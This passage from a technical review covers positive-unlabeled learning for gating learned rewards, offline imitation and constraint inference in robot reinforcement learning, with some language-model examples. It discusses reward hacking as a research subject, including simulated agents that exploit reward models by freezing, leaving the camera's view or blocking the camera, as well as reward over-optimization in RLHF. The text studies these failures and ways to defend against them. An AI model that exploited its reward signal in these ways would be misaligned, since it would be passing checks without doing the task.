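They also considered modeling the distribution of annotated images and closing the gate wherever an image is too unlikely. This would need no rollouts, but they judged it much harder than training a classifier, which only has to find the boundary.

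The class prior η determines how familiar a state must be for the gate to open. The best PU score is η · r(s), where r(s) is now the density of a state in the annotated data divided by its density in the buffer, so the gate opens where r(s) is greater than 1/(2η). At η = 0.25, a state must be more than twice as common in the annotated data as in the buffer. The threshold for r(s) falls to 1 at η = 0.5 and to 0.71 at η = 0.7.

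A positive-negative gate with GAIL's loss has a best score of r/(1 + r), which also exceeds 0.5 when r is greater than 1. With unlimited data and no floor on the loss, it would therefore open on the same states as a PU gate with η = 0.5. Any advantage of the PU gate at that setting must come from the floor or from how the losses behave with limited data.

### Results on the three tasks

In Xu and Denil's experiments, the annotations were the simulator's true rewards. The annotated trajectories came from different stages of an expert policy's training, from random movement to full skill. Each task had as many annotated trajectories as it had demonstrations in the imitation experiments. The comparison included the plain reward model and four safeguards: the lowest prediction from an ensemble of reward models, a positive-negative gate, an unbiased PU gate and a non-negative PU gate.

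On the walking task, the agent with the plain reward model soon stopped improving. The agent with the ensemble did better at first but then got worse, because none of the ensemble's members made reliable predictions in the states the agent had reached. All three gates worked well.

On lifting, the agent with the non-negative PU gate did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The other four methods performed worse, with similar results to one another. The agent with the positive-negative gate improved and then slowly declined, which Xu and Denil attribute to overfitting on the annotated states. On stacking, the two agents performed similarly at first, but the one with the positive-negative gate then leveled off and declined, while the one with the non-negative gate reached optimal performance.

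The lifting result fits the calculation above. The unbiased gate, which has no floor, did no better than the positive-negative gate, so the floor seems to account for most of the gain, probably by keeping the gate from closing on every state outside the annotated set.

Xu and Denil also measured whether the models gave too much or too little reward on lifting. The plain model gave too much and the positive-negative gate gave too little, but the resulting policies were about equally good. Raising η opens the PU gate on more states, so changing η moves the gate between these extremes. The errors were smallest and the policy was best at η = 0.5, a value found by search, as with imitation.

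Their table of settings lists both η and the slack β as 0.7 for the stacking gate, while β is 0 in every other experiment. With these settings, the discriminator could score the annotated states at 0.63 and every rollout near 0 without triggering a reversed step. The gate would then be closed to the agent everywhere, which the floor is supposed to prevent. The value for β may be a misprint, so anyone reproducing the experiment should also try β = 0.

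The non-negative gate also caught the three exploits. It cut the reward to zero after the walker stopped moving and as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, and it detected the blocked camera in stacking. But these examples come from agents trained on the plain reward model. Training on the gated reward would push an agent toward whatever mistakes remain in it. Agents trained this way had strong true performance on lifting and stacking, which suggests that they found no serious mistakes in those tasks.

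The walking example is harder to explain because a still image doesn't show speed. If the networks received one frame at a time, the gate must have reacted to something unusual about the pose, and it might not have switched off the reward for a figure frozen in an ordinary stride.

The gate must have stayed open on many rollouts in the test with differently shaped blocks, since performance remained near the optimum. Ignoring the blocks helped in this task, but it means the gate can't be relied on to detect every unfamiliar image.

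### Where the gate can fail

Every state outside the annotated region has a reward of zero, so the reward can't guide the agent back. This mattered less in Xu and Denil's experiments because the annotations included random early movement, and an untrained agent started in familiar states. If a team annotates only expert trajectories, an untrained robot arm may get no reward until it reaches a familiar state by chance.

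*Negative rewards.* Zero is a safe default only if it is the lowest possible reward, as Xu and Denil state. Suppose the reward is −1 at each step until the banana is in the air. A closed gate would replace −1 with 0, so the agent would get more reward by hiding from the camera than by trying to lift. Adding 1 to every reward before applying the gate solves this, but it can change whether the agent prefers long or short episodes. Another solution is to give untrusted states the lowest possible reward instead of zero.

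*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) does something similar for language models. If a word, or part of one, would practically never occur at that point in the reward model's training data, the method assigns it the lowest possible *value*, meaning the total of present and future rewards. With a lowest reward of −1 and a discount of 1% per step, that value is −100. This is stricter than a gate, which removes the reward in an unfamiliar state but still lets the agent pass through it to collect rewards later. The paper's measurements support the idea of limiting a reward model to familiar data. The reward model agreed with a stronger reference model on 75.9% of comparisons between familiar responses but on only 58.1% of those between unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%.

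A PU gate can withhold reward from good behavior that nobody annotated. Its discriminator is trained to recognize states that resemble the annotated ones, not to detect the reward model's errors, so a new grasp can lose its reward even if the reward model scores it correctly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimeter. Of the initial policy's 88 successes in 512 attempts, 85 had moved another drawer that far. Training with the rule reduced the successes to 25. Their rule used a measured distance instead of a learned discriminator, but a PU gate could have the same effect if it removed the reward from most successes.

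An improving agent can cause this problem even with annotated states. Suppose the banana is in the air in 20% of the annotated states, which include many clumsy attempts, and in 60% of the buffer once the agent has learned to lift. The density ratio is then 0.33, so the optimal score for these states is 0.17 at η = 0.5 and only 0.33 at η = 1. Without the floor, an ideal gate would close on the states with the highest true reward. Xu and Denil's agents learned to lift anyway, so their discriminator probably never got close to this optimum. To reduce this risk, the annotated set should contain plenty of successes.

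*Mistakes in familiar-looking states.* Luo and colleagues also trained the drawer robot on the unmodified scores of Robometer, a reward model that compares video with a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. The initial policy already made this mistake in 14% of attempts, and the images looked ordinary. Robometer gave these failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. A gate that looks for unfamiliar states would probably not close on them.

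This kind of error is easier to find before training than after. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy once, have its outcomes labeled, and check whether any important type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. On the drawer task, they compare it with the average score of all attempts. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether the failure would become more common, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

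### Current alternatives

Hard cutoffs are still in use, often combined with a softer rule. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a robot's progress through each stage of a task and set this part of the reward to zero when the image is too far from the expert's data. At smaller distances, they mix the network's estimate with one from the most similar expert frames. Their method did well on 14 simulated tasks, but they didn't test it without the cutoff. *RARM* (2026) rewards only confident forward progress along a single successful demonstration. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward gradually as uncertainty grows and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds. For language models, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens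 on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from the whole range of rewards possible under a model. Their formula gives the average prediction at one extreme and the minimum, which Xu and Denil's ensemble used, at the other. Dai and colleagues warn that ensemble members can all make the same mistake on unfamiliar data, which is consistent with the ensemble's decline on the walking task.

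These alternatives have a practical advantage over the PU gate because they don't need a class prior, but they need a usable measure of distance or uncertainty. Xu and Denil didn't compare their gate with a distance-based cutoff, so it is unclear whether training on rollouts is worth the extra difficulty.

A team can test any of these gates by annotating a random sample of buffer states and comparing the reward model's errors where the gate is open with its errors where it is closed. The agent can exploit large overestimates where the gate is open. If errors are small where the gate is closed, the gate is discarding useful reward. If errors are about the same in both cases, the gate is not measuring reliability. For a PU gate, the share of sampled states with acceptably small errors also directly estimates η.

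## Adapting the method to logged data, flawed demonstrations and language models

The methods so far collect new rollouts during training by running each updated policy on the arm. Many robotics teams would rather not run a half-trained policy on real hardware, but they have logs of earlier attempts by people, scripts and older controllers. A log is a fixed unlabeled pool, so its class prior η stays constant. A team can estimate η once by hand-labeling a random sample of the log, then use that estimate throughout training.

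A fixed pool also removes a source of correction. In online training, a policy that exploits a failure the reward model scores too highly fills the buffer with examples of that failure, which lowers the failure's score. Offline training adds no such examples, so the score stays high until a person notices.

### Learning a reward from a log

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained reward models on logs from a simulated Jaco arm. The labeled positives are states from successful episodes, and the rest of the log is unlabeled. Their method, ORIL, has three steps:

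1. Split the unlabeled episodes in half, and train the reward model on the demonstrations and one of the halves.
2. Use the model to assign a reward to every state in the log.
3. Train a policy on the whole log with offline reinforcement learning.

The loss is the unbiased PU risk without a floor. The reward is the model's score instead of −log(1 − D), so it can't exceed 1 and needs no cap. The split limits overfitting. A network that has memorized an unlabeled success as a failure gives that episode no reward, and the split confines this error to half the log.

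ORIL's last step is critic-regularized regression, which trains the policy to copy only the logged actions that a critic scores above the policy's own choice. This keeps the policy close to the logged behavior. Żołna and colleagues also tried an off-policy version of GAIL offline, using the D4PG learner from Xu and Denil's experiments, but its returns were close to zero.

The test conditions suited PU learning unusually well. Each of the four tasks had 8,000 logged episodes, and each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration. Because this selection was random, SCAR holds by construction, at least for whole episodes. The demonstrations also come from the same source as the rest of the log, so a model can't identify them by an irrelevant cue such as gripper color. A team that adds new human recordings to an old log would have neither advantage. The paper puts the share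 of successful episodes at about 25%, which would give about 125 demonstrations per task, but it lists between 161 and 298. The true share must therefore have been higher, perhaps 60% in the banana-stacking task.

The table shows average returns over three runs. The ordinary loss, TRAIL and the PU loss differ only in how the reward model is trained, and the last column uses the true reward.

| Task | Cloning (better of two versions) | Ordinary loss | TRAIL | PU loss | True reward |
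|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 303 | 295 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 146 | 241 | 266 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 173 | 224 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 210 | 232 | 178 | 257 | 300 |

On the box and insertion tasks, learning a reward with the ordinary loss accounts for most of the gain over cloning. On the banana task, it accounts for slightly less than half of the gain, and on the sliding task it does worse than cloning. The PU loss improves on the ordinary loss by 2 to 41 points. TRAIL does slightly better than the PU loss on two tasks and much worse on the banana task. Żołna and colleagues describe their results as close to those with the true reward, but on the sliding task the gap is nearly a third.

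They also doubled four logs from other control tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's performance held up on two of these tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two, while the performance of cloning the whole log fell by 20% to 37%. Adding that many failures cuts the true η roughly in half, so a team that extends a log this way should re-estimate η.

### Weighting the log instead

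A simpler approach uses no reward or critic. It clones the whole log but gives more weight to actions that resemble the expert's. Xu, Zhan and colleagues proposed a version that gets these weights from a discriminator in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022). A weight that depends on a single step can undervalue an action that looks nothing like the expert's but still leads to a good state.

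Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, make the weights look ahead. Their labeled positives are expert states, without the expert's actions, and the unlabeled pool is a log that may come from other tasks. The method, TAILO, works as follows:

1. Train a discriminator on the demonstrations and the whole log with the non-negative PU loss and η = 0.2.
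2. Average its raw score over each logged trajectory, and take the lowest-scoring 80% as *safe negatives*.
3. Train a second discriminator D(s) with the demonstrations as positives and the safe negatives as negatives.
4. Clone the whole log, giving step i the weight

W_i = Σ_j 0.998^j · [D(s_{i+j}) / (1 − D(s_{i+j}))]^1.25.

A state with a score of 0.9 contributes 15.6 to this sum, a state with 0.5 contributes 1, and a state with 0.1 contributes 0.06. A good state 500 steps ahead still counts for 37% of its value, so the steps leading to it get credit. If a recording ends early, the formula repeats its last state. Step 2 scores whole trajectories because an irrelevant one tends to score low throughout. The method doesn't pick safe positives this way, because a trajectory with one useful stretch may have only a middling average.

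In step 3, the second discriminator uses the ordinary loss if the expert and the logged robot have the same kind of body, and the PU loss if they don't. When the bodies differ, even a good logged movement looks unlike the expert's, but a discriminator trained with the PU loss is more likely to classify it as good.

Yan and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to η. One likely reason is that step 2 uses only the ranking of the trajectories, and with enough data, changing η rescales the PU scores without changing their order. But the method still relies on a guess about the proportion of failures, which is now the 80% in step 2. That guess suits their main dataset, where 200,000 steps come from an expert and a million from a random policy. In a log where half the attempts succeed, the same setting would count many successes as safe negatives, and the ordinary loss in step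 3 would not correct this. So a team using TAILO still needs a rough idea of the prior.

The main experiment used a single expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots, with 5% to 50% of the logged steps deleted. TAILO was the most stable method and generally did better than the alternatives, including ORIL. Two leading methods often collapsed because they need unbroken trajectories to learn their value functions. These results are good evidence for the look-ahead weights but weaker evidence for the PU loss, because the methods differ in several ways at once. Random behavior is also much easier to distinguish from expert behavior than nearly expert behavior is.

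### Reachable goals and risky skills

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies PU learning to policies that must reach many different goals, such as placing an object at any chosen spot. Pairing logged steps with goals from elsewhere in the log yields more training examples, but many of the goals are unreachable from the steps they are paired with, and training on those pairs makes the policy worse. The labeled positives are combinations of state, action and goal in which the robot reached the goal later in the same trajectory. Steps paired with random goals are unlabeled.

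The classifier can memorize little because its only input is the critic's estimate of how many steps the goal would take. It uses the non-negative loss with η = 0.5. The program then weights each goal by exp(score). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a goal that seems certain to be reachable gets at most 2.7 times the weight of one that seems unreachable, and errors in η therefore do fairly little harm.

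However, the positives are a biased sample because they never include goals that the robot could reach only by joining parts of two trajectories. Those goals are the reason for trying random pairs, but the classifier can identify them only if the critic has already learned the connection between the trajectories.

With one offline learner, TD3BC, the weighting raised the average score for rotating a block from 32.8 to 49.4 over ten runs. With another, MCQ, the score for pushing an object barely changed (38.0 to 38.1). With 10% expert data, the weighting raised TD3BC's pushing score from 4.6 to 28.3, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the benefit shrinks when the log contains little expert data. The main comparisons are with uniform sampling and other weighting schemes, so they don't show whether an ordinary classifier would have done as well.

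This paper and the one by Yan and colleagues also repeat the misprint in Guo and colleagues' final objective, which has a maximum where the sign convention requires a minimum.

In safety work, the labeled positive may be the unsafe class, so a score near 1 means danger rather than success. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, train a network to predict whether a *skill*, a short code for a sequence of ten actions, is dangerous in a given state. The labeled positives are pairs of state and skill that lead to a safety violation, such as a fall, within ten steps. All other pairs are unlabeled, because a skill can bring the robot close to a fall without causing one in that time.

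Before the robot acts, the program draws 512 candidate skills and keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk. It fits a new distribution to those, draws again, and repeats this for six rounds. The robot then carries out a skill from the final distribution. New experience goes into the positive or the unlabeled set as the predictor keeps training, so the prior once more changes during training, which a fixed log avoids.

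Swapping the classes also swaps the effects of a wrong η. If the prior is too high, a reward model scores failures too highly, whereas a risk predictor makes the robot overcautious. The dangerous error for a risk predictor is therefore a prior that is too low.

This may not be a PU problem. If "unsafe" means a violation within ten steps, every unsafe pair in the data is already labeled, and ordinary classification is correct. PU learning helps only if "unsafe" also covers near misses, but then the SCAR assumption fails because the labeled pairs are the ones closest to a violation.

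Zhang and Guo compared their method with three others on four simulated robots, with three runs each. They scored each method by dividing its reward per time step by the total number of violations during training. Their method scored best on three robots, though on the humanoid it led by only 0.72 to 0.71. Removing the risk predictor clearly worsened the results on both robots where they tried it. They didn't compare the PU loss with an ordinary one, so the results support predicting risk more than PU learning.

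### When the demonstrations contain mistakes

All these methods assume that their positives are labeled correctly. That assumption would fail if the 50 recordings of the banana task were an unsorted mix of 25 clean lifts and 25 clumsy ones. Wang and colleagues handle this case with UID, a method that reverses the roles, using the agent's rollouts as the labeled class and the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture.

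The prior η (α in the paper) is now the share of the demonstrations that resemble the agent's current behavior. The remaining demonstrations, with density p_R, are the ones worth imitating:

p_E = η · p_A + (1 − η) · p_R,

where p_A is the density of the agent's rollouts. Nobody knows which demonstrations belong to p_R, but subtraction again gives its contribution, (1 − η) · p_R = p_E − η · p_A. With 1 still on the expert's side, the discriminator maximizes

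min(0, E_expert[log D] − η · E_agent[log D]) + η · E_agent[log(1 − D)].

The expression inside the minimum is the contribution of the remaining demonstrations. It should never be positive, so the minimum serves the same purpose as the floor in the non-negative estimator. When the minimum isn't active, the best score is D = 1 − η/r, where r = p_E/p_A, by the same calculation as for the PU loss. (The formula in the paper's theorem mistakenly swaps η and 1 − η.) The usual reward, −log(1 − D), is then log r + log(1/η).

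The table applies this to demonstrations that are half good and half poor, with η = 0.5.

| Agent's share of good behavior | UID reward, good | UID reward, poor | GAIL reward, good | GAIL reward, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Early in training, the agent mostly behaves like the poor demonstrations, so those receive almost no reward and the good ones receive a lot. This difference shrinks as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues call this *self-paced* learning, in which the agent learns from good examples first and gradually takes in the rest.

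However, the bottom row shows that once the agent behaves well more often than the demonstrators did, the reward is higher for the poor behavior. According to the paper's own theorem, training ends when the agent matches all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. GAIL has the same end point, and its reward is higher for the same behavior in every row, but by a smaller margin. Any lasting advantage over GAIL must therefore come from the path training takes or from stopping early.

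#### What the reversal assumes about the agent

The method assumes that a share η of the demonstrations looks like the agent's current behavior. An untrained arm often does things that appear in none of the demonstrations, such as waving above the tray, so p_E − η · p_A is negative for those behaviors. Setting η too high in ordinary PU learning causes the same failure, and the minimum only limits the damage.

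It also assumes that the agent starts out closer to the poor demonstrations than to the good ones. In one of the paper's tests, the poor demonstrations came from earlier stages of the expert's own training, which a learning agent will resemble. Human mistakes may be different. An operator who pauses, takes a long detour or lets go too early after a perfect grasp doesn't move like an untrained arm, so the discriminator would treat these recordings as worth imitating. If the agent started from a policy cloned from all 50 recordings, it would be in the middle row of the table, where good and poor behavior earn the same reward.

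#### Experiments and the case against PU-GAIL

Wang and colleagues tested UID on three simulated walking and running robots. The demonstrations came in equal parts from an expert and three worse policies, which were either taken from stages of the expert's training or made by adding random noise to the expert's actions. UID raised the average reward by 8% to 52% in all 12 comparisons with GAIL and a GAIL variant. The improvement over GAIL itself was statistically significant in four of six cases.

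On one robot they also varied the share of good demonstrations from a half down to a sixth. UID clearly outperformed GAIL even as the data got worse, while a competing method that estimates a confidence for each demonstration lost its advantage once fewer than a quarter were good. Setting η to 0.7 worked best in most of these mixtures, so they treat η as a setting to tune. In a test with human data, a robot arm had to learn to fit a nut onto a peg from ten recordings, only three of them good, and UID did better than the four other methods.

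They also tested the discriminators directly. GAIL's discriminator classified both good and poor demonstrations as expert, while UID's separated them much better. The accuracy of UID's discriminator on the good demonstrations then fell during training, which they present as evidence of self-pacing. The drop is also consistent with the table's less favorable prediction that the reward for good behavior falls as the agent learns it.

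PU-GAIL brought no clear improvement over GAIL in these tests, which the paper attributes to PU-GAIL treating all demonstrations as equally reliable. Treating the rollouts as unlabeled can't raise the quality of what the agent copies. But UID's ideal end point is the same mixture of good and poor behavior, so this argument doesn't show that UID's best achievable performance is higher.

If someone can pick out even a few good recordings, it is safer to keep only those as the positives and move the rest to the unlabeled pool. The problem then has the same form as ORIL's, and the method doesn't depend on which mistakes the agent makes.

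### A teacher's answers as positives

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, take the idea to language models. Distillation means training a small model, the student, with the help of a larger one, the teacher. The method is for organizations that want to run the student on their own machines and can't afford human ratings or a separate reward model. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's answers. After that, each prompt goes through four steps:

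1. Get one answer from the teacher, the labeled positive.
2. Sample K answers from the student, the unlabeled examples.
3. Prompt the student to score each of its own answers, with the teacher's answer as a reference.
4. Turn the scores into target shares, and train the student so that its relative probabilities for the K answers move toward those shares.

A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. The teacher answers each prompt only once, whereas a teacher that judged every sample would make K judgments per prompt.

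Let s_k be the score of answer k and s* the score that the student gives the teacher's answer when it compares that answer with itself. The margin is m_k = s_k − s*, and the target share of answer k is proportional to

σ(γ · m_k) · exp(m_k/τ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and γ and τ control how sharply the shares differ. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 1.00 and two student answers score 0.95 and 0.20. With τ = 1.2, the paper's setting, and γ = 1, their target shares are 75% and 25%.

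Kou and colleagues prove that a higher score always means a higher share, but the scores come from the student, which may score its own work incorrectly. They also prove that the average margin under the target shares is within τ · log K of the best possible margin. With τ = 1.2 and K = 3 answers, this limit is about 1.3. That exceeds the full range of scores between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is trivial for such scores.

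The experiments covered two kinds of creative writing, two kinds of mathematics problems and two tasks with images, each with two student models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model judged the students' answers against those of GPT-4o. Compared with imitation alone, the method raised the share of wins in all 12 combinations of task and model, by 1.5 to 35 percentage points. On the image tasks, the students still lost most comparisons, winning 15% to 43%. In all 12 combinations, the method also did better than one that used the same teacher answers and self-scoring but turned the scores into ordinary rewards.

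Part of the gain may come from more training on the teacher's answers. On geometry problems, one student won 45.7% of comparisons after the first round of imitation, 60.8% after a second round, and 63.8% with the new method. The paper's claim that a second round of imitation makes students worse holds for its writing and image tasks but not for geometry.

Very little of this is PU risk estimation, because the method has no class prior or floor and doesn't estimate the loss on bad answers by subtraction. The only parts that come from PU learning are the trusted positive and the decision not to call every low-scoring sample a failure, since a student can be right in a different way from the teacher. Subtracting s* multiplies every exponential term by the same factor, which cancels when the shares are normalized to sum to 1, so s* matters only through the sigmoid. Because the shares always sum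 to 1, some answer gets a high target even if all K are wrong. A correct class prior would at least reflect that such a group contains few good answers.

The paper on chest X-ray reports mentioned earlier is closer to PU learning in this respect, because it estimates a class prior during training. A full PU version of distillation would train a discriminator with the teacher's answers as positives and the student's as unlabeled data. It would probably have the gripper-color problem too, because the discriminator could use phrasing to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, whether or not they are right.

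## Learning a safety constraint by moving the classification threshold

The methods so far use demonstrations to teach a task. For a safety constraint, the task reward is already known, and the demonstrations must reveal a rule the reward leaves out. Suppose the arm must carry the banana to a bowl at the far end of the tray and earns more reward for a shorter path. The straight path crosses the side where a person stands, so the expert goes around and earns less than it could. A policy trained only on the reward takes the straight path.

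*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) infers from this gap in reward that a higher-reward trajectory must break the rule somewhere, because the expert would have taken any allowed path that earned more. The method divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell from every higher-reward trajectory and none from the demonstrations. If nine of a higher-reward trajectory's ten cells also appear in demonstrations, the tenth must be unsafe.

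Usually the reward doesn't show which of the policy's states are forbidden, so the policy's states are unlabeled and the demonstrated states are the positives. For example, if the straight path takes 400 steps and 300 of them are over the forbidden side, the other 100 are harmless, and the feasible share η of the unlabeled states is 0.25.

This reasoning fails if the expert takes needless detours, because a legitimate shortcut then looks like a violation. It also can't be used to identify a rule if following it never lowers the reward, because no trajectory earns more by entering the forbidden area.

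### The maximum-entropy baseline

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) made the idea probabilistic. In its model, an allowed trajectory has a probability proportional to exp(β · reward), where β measures how closely the expert pursues reward, and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. Suppose there are only two routes, β is 1, and the straight route earns one point more than the detour. If both are allowed, the expert takes the detour 27% of the time, so ten detours in a row have a probability of about two in a million. Forbidding the straight route raises that probability to 1. The algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely.

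That works for a finite list of candidate constraints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a constraint network, ζ(s), which they train by following the gradient

E_expert[∇ log ζ(s)] − E_policy[∇ log ζ(s)].

Each update raises ζ on the expert's states and lowers it on the policy's. A regularizer also pushes ζ toward 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. After each round of updates, the policy trains again under the new constraint. This method later became known as maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL). *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists maximum entropy among the most studied approaches for deterministic environments.

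The two terms conflict wherever the expert and the policy visit the same states. If the expert spends 10% of its time in some region and the policy spends 12%, ζ falls there (ignoring the regularizer), even though the demonstrations show that the region is safe. If both spend 10%, the terms cancel on average, and ζ moves up or down with the noise in each batch. In Peng and Billard's second paper on constraints, from August 2024, MECL classified some demonstrated states as infeasible on a robot-arm task.

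The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a policy that obeys the rule behaves more like the expert. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the same basic loop, alternating between training a constrained policy and training a classifier to separate the policy's states from the expert's.

### From "demonstrated" to "feasible"

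In their first paper, from July 2024, Peng and Billard train the constraint network with GAIL's loss, which counts every policy state as a negative. They keep this loss and correct the classification threshold after training, whereas Xu and Denil correct the loss during training.

Like Elkan and Noto's classifier, the trained network separates labeled from unlabeled examples, so under SCAR its ideal output is

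ζ(s) = f · Pr(feasible | s),

where f is the label frequency.

A state is more likely feasible than not when Pr(feasible | s) is above 0.5, which means ζ(s) is above 0.5f. Moving the threshold to 0.5f therefore gives the same classification as dividing the scores by f.

The loss averages each set separately, so the demonstrations and the policy's states have equal weight, however many there are of each. For every unit of labeled feasible data there are η units of unlabeled feasible data, so

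f = 1/(1 + η),

which agrees with the conversion that Bekker and Davis give for two-sample data. With η = 0.25, f is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.4.

If SCAR holds exactly and every state is either allowed or forbidden, any threshold between 0 and 0.8 gives the right answer. A feasible state is then four times as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's data, so its ideal score is 4/5 = 0.8, and an infeasible state's score is 0. The threshold matters when the network blurs the boundary or the expert and the policy favor different feasible states. In the region where the expert spends 10% of its time and the policy 12%, the ideal score is 0.10/0.22 = 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly forbid the region and a threshold of 0.4 would allow it.

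The moved threshold is more lenient than a cutoff of one half on the PU score η · r(s) from the earlier sections. Pr(feasible | s) describes the demonstrations and the policy's states together, while η · r(s) describes only the policy's states. At η = 0.25, the moved threshold accepts any state where the density ratio r(s) is above 0.67, but the PU score cutoff requires r(s) to be above 2. This difference matters for a safety model because accepting an infeasible state is the dangerous mistake.

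### Do the tuned thresholds match the theory?

Peng and Billard suggest estimating f by the highest score on any demonstration state, or treating f as a setting that expresses the user's belief about how much of the space is forbidden. They chose the second option and tuned f. Their thresholds were 0.2 in the Point-Circle and Point-Obstacle environments and 0.3 in Ant-Wall.

They don't compare these values with their formula, but the loss sets a lower bound on f. Since η is at most 1, equal weighting makes f at least 0.5 and the threshold at least 0.25.

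| Threshold | Implied f | Implied η | Accepts states where r(s) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 (Ant-Wall) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 (Point-Circle, Point-Obstacle) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The two thresholds of 0.2 are tuning parameters. They can't be estimates of 0.5f, because they would imply a feasible share of 1.5, which is impossible. The threshold of 0.3 for Ant-Wall could be an estimate of 0.5f, but it would mean two thirds of the unlabeled states were feasible.

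Peng and Billard's method also trains on stored states from earlier rounds, which changes the mixture but probably doesn't explain the low values. The stored states are those the network scores as most clearly infeasible. If the loss averages them together with the policy's states, they lower η and raise the correct threshold. For example, filling half of the unlabeled batch with infeasible stored states would reduce η from 0.25 to 0.125 and raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.44. If the stored states instead have a separate term in the loss, they leave f unchanged, because f depends only on feasible data. An f of 0.4 would require the unlabeled feasible states to have 1.5 times the total weight of the demonstrations, which could happen only if the code weights the two sets differently from the printed loss.

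A low threshold may still work well in practice. When the policy obeys the rule and behaves like the expert, η is 1, every visited state has an ideal score of 0.5, and the correct threshold is 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 is slightly lower, which leaves some room for noise. It also tolerates larger violations of SCAR, because states that the policy visits up to four times as often as the expert still count as feasible. However, more infeasible states near the boundary also count as feasible. A team with a simulator can tune this trade-off against the true rule, but on a real robot someone would have to label some of the policy's states.

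### The training loop

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Train the policy for a limited number of steps, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward in every state that the network classifies as infeasible.
2. Run the policy from the demonstrations' starting points and keep only the trajectories that pass a reward filter.
3. Train the constraint network on the demonstrations, the remaining trajectories and the stored states.
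4. Add the most clearly infeasible of the new states to the store.

The penalty formula in the July paper has the wrong sign. It subtracts the penalty times an indicator that is 1 for feasible states, so code that follows it literally would penalize the agent for obeying the constraint. The August paper sets the indicator to 1 for infeasible states, which is correct.

#### The policy filter

Training the policy fully in every iteration would take too long, but a half-trained policy may visit places the expert had no reason to visit. The network then classifies those places as infeasible, which restricts the next policy further, and both the network and the policy can get steadily worse. Peng and Billard therefore keep a trajectory only if its return is at least 1 + α times that of the demonstration from the same starting point. They set α to 0.05 in Point-Circle and Ant-Wall, which allows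 for an expert slightly below the optimum, and to 0 in Point-Obstacle.

The filter also reduces the conflict in the baseline. A policy that obeys the rule should earn no more than a near-optimal expert, so with α = 0.05 most of its trajectories fail the filter and the network doesn't learn to reject them. But if the policy finds a legitimate path that earns much more than the expert's, that path will pass the filter and the network will probably learn to reject it.

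The formula also assumes positive returns. In Point-Obstacle, the reward is mostly the negative distance to the target. If a demonstration there had a return of −100, setting α to 0.05 would admit trajectories with returns as low as −105, which are worse than the expert's. An α of 0 avoids this.

#### Constraint forgetting and memory replay

Suppose the first policy carries the banana straight across the forbidden side, and the network learns to forbid that side. The next policy avoids it, so its rollouts contain no states from there. Training on other states can still change the network's scores for the forbidden side, and part of it can become feasible again. Peng and Billard call this *constraint forgetting*. Methods that keep a list of forbidden cells don't have this problem, because they never remove a cell.

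They show this happening to MECL in Point-Obstacle. By iteration 18, the network had identified most of the infeasible area. By iteration 26, the policy had moved close to the demonstrations, and the conflicting updates had caused the network to stop classifying part of that area as infeasible. In iteration 30, the policy entered that part and violated the true constraint.

Their remedy, *constraint memory replay*, ranks the newly sampled states that the network classifies as infeasible by score and stores the lowest half, third or fifth, depending on the environment. Storing whole trajectories would also include many feasible states, which could make the forbidden region too large.

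The store can also preserve mistakes. If the network gives a low score to a safe region that the expert never visited, states from that region go into the store, and later training keeps treating them as negatives. Only demonstrations in or near the region would raise the scores again. A team could guard against this by having a person review a sample of the stored states.

#### Where the unsafe trajectories come from

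The loop learns from policies that break the rule, which is acceptable in a simulator but not near a real person. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) criticize such methods for this reason in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They point out that training offline doesn't fully solve the problem, because the main existing offline method still needs logs from policies that may have broken the rule.

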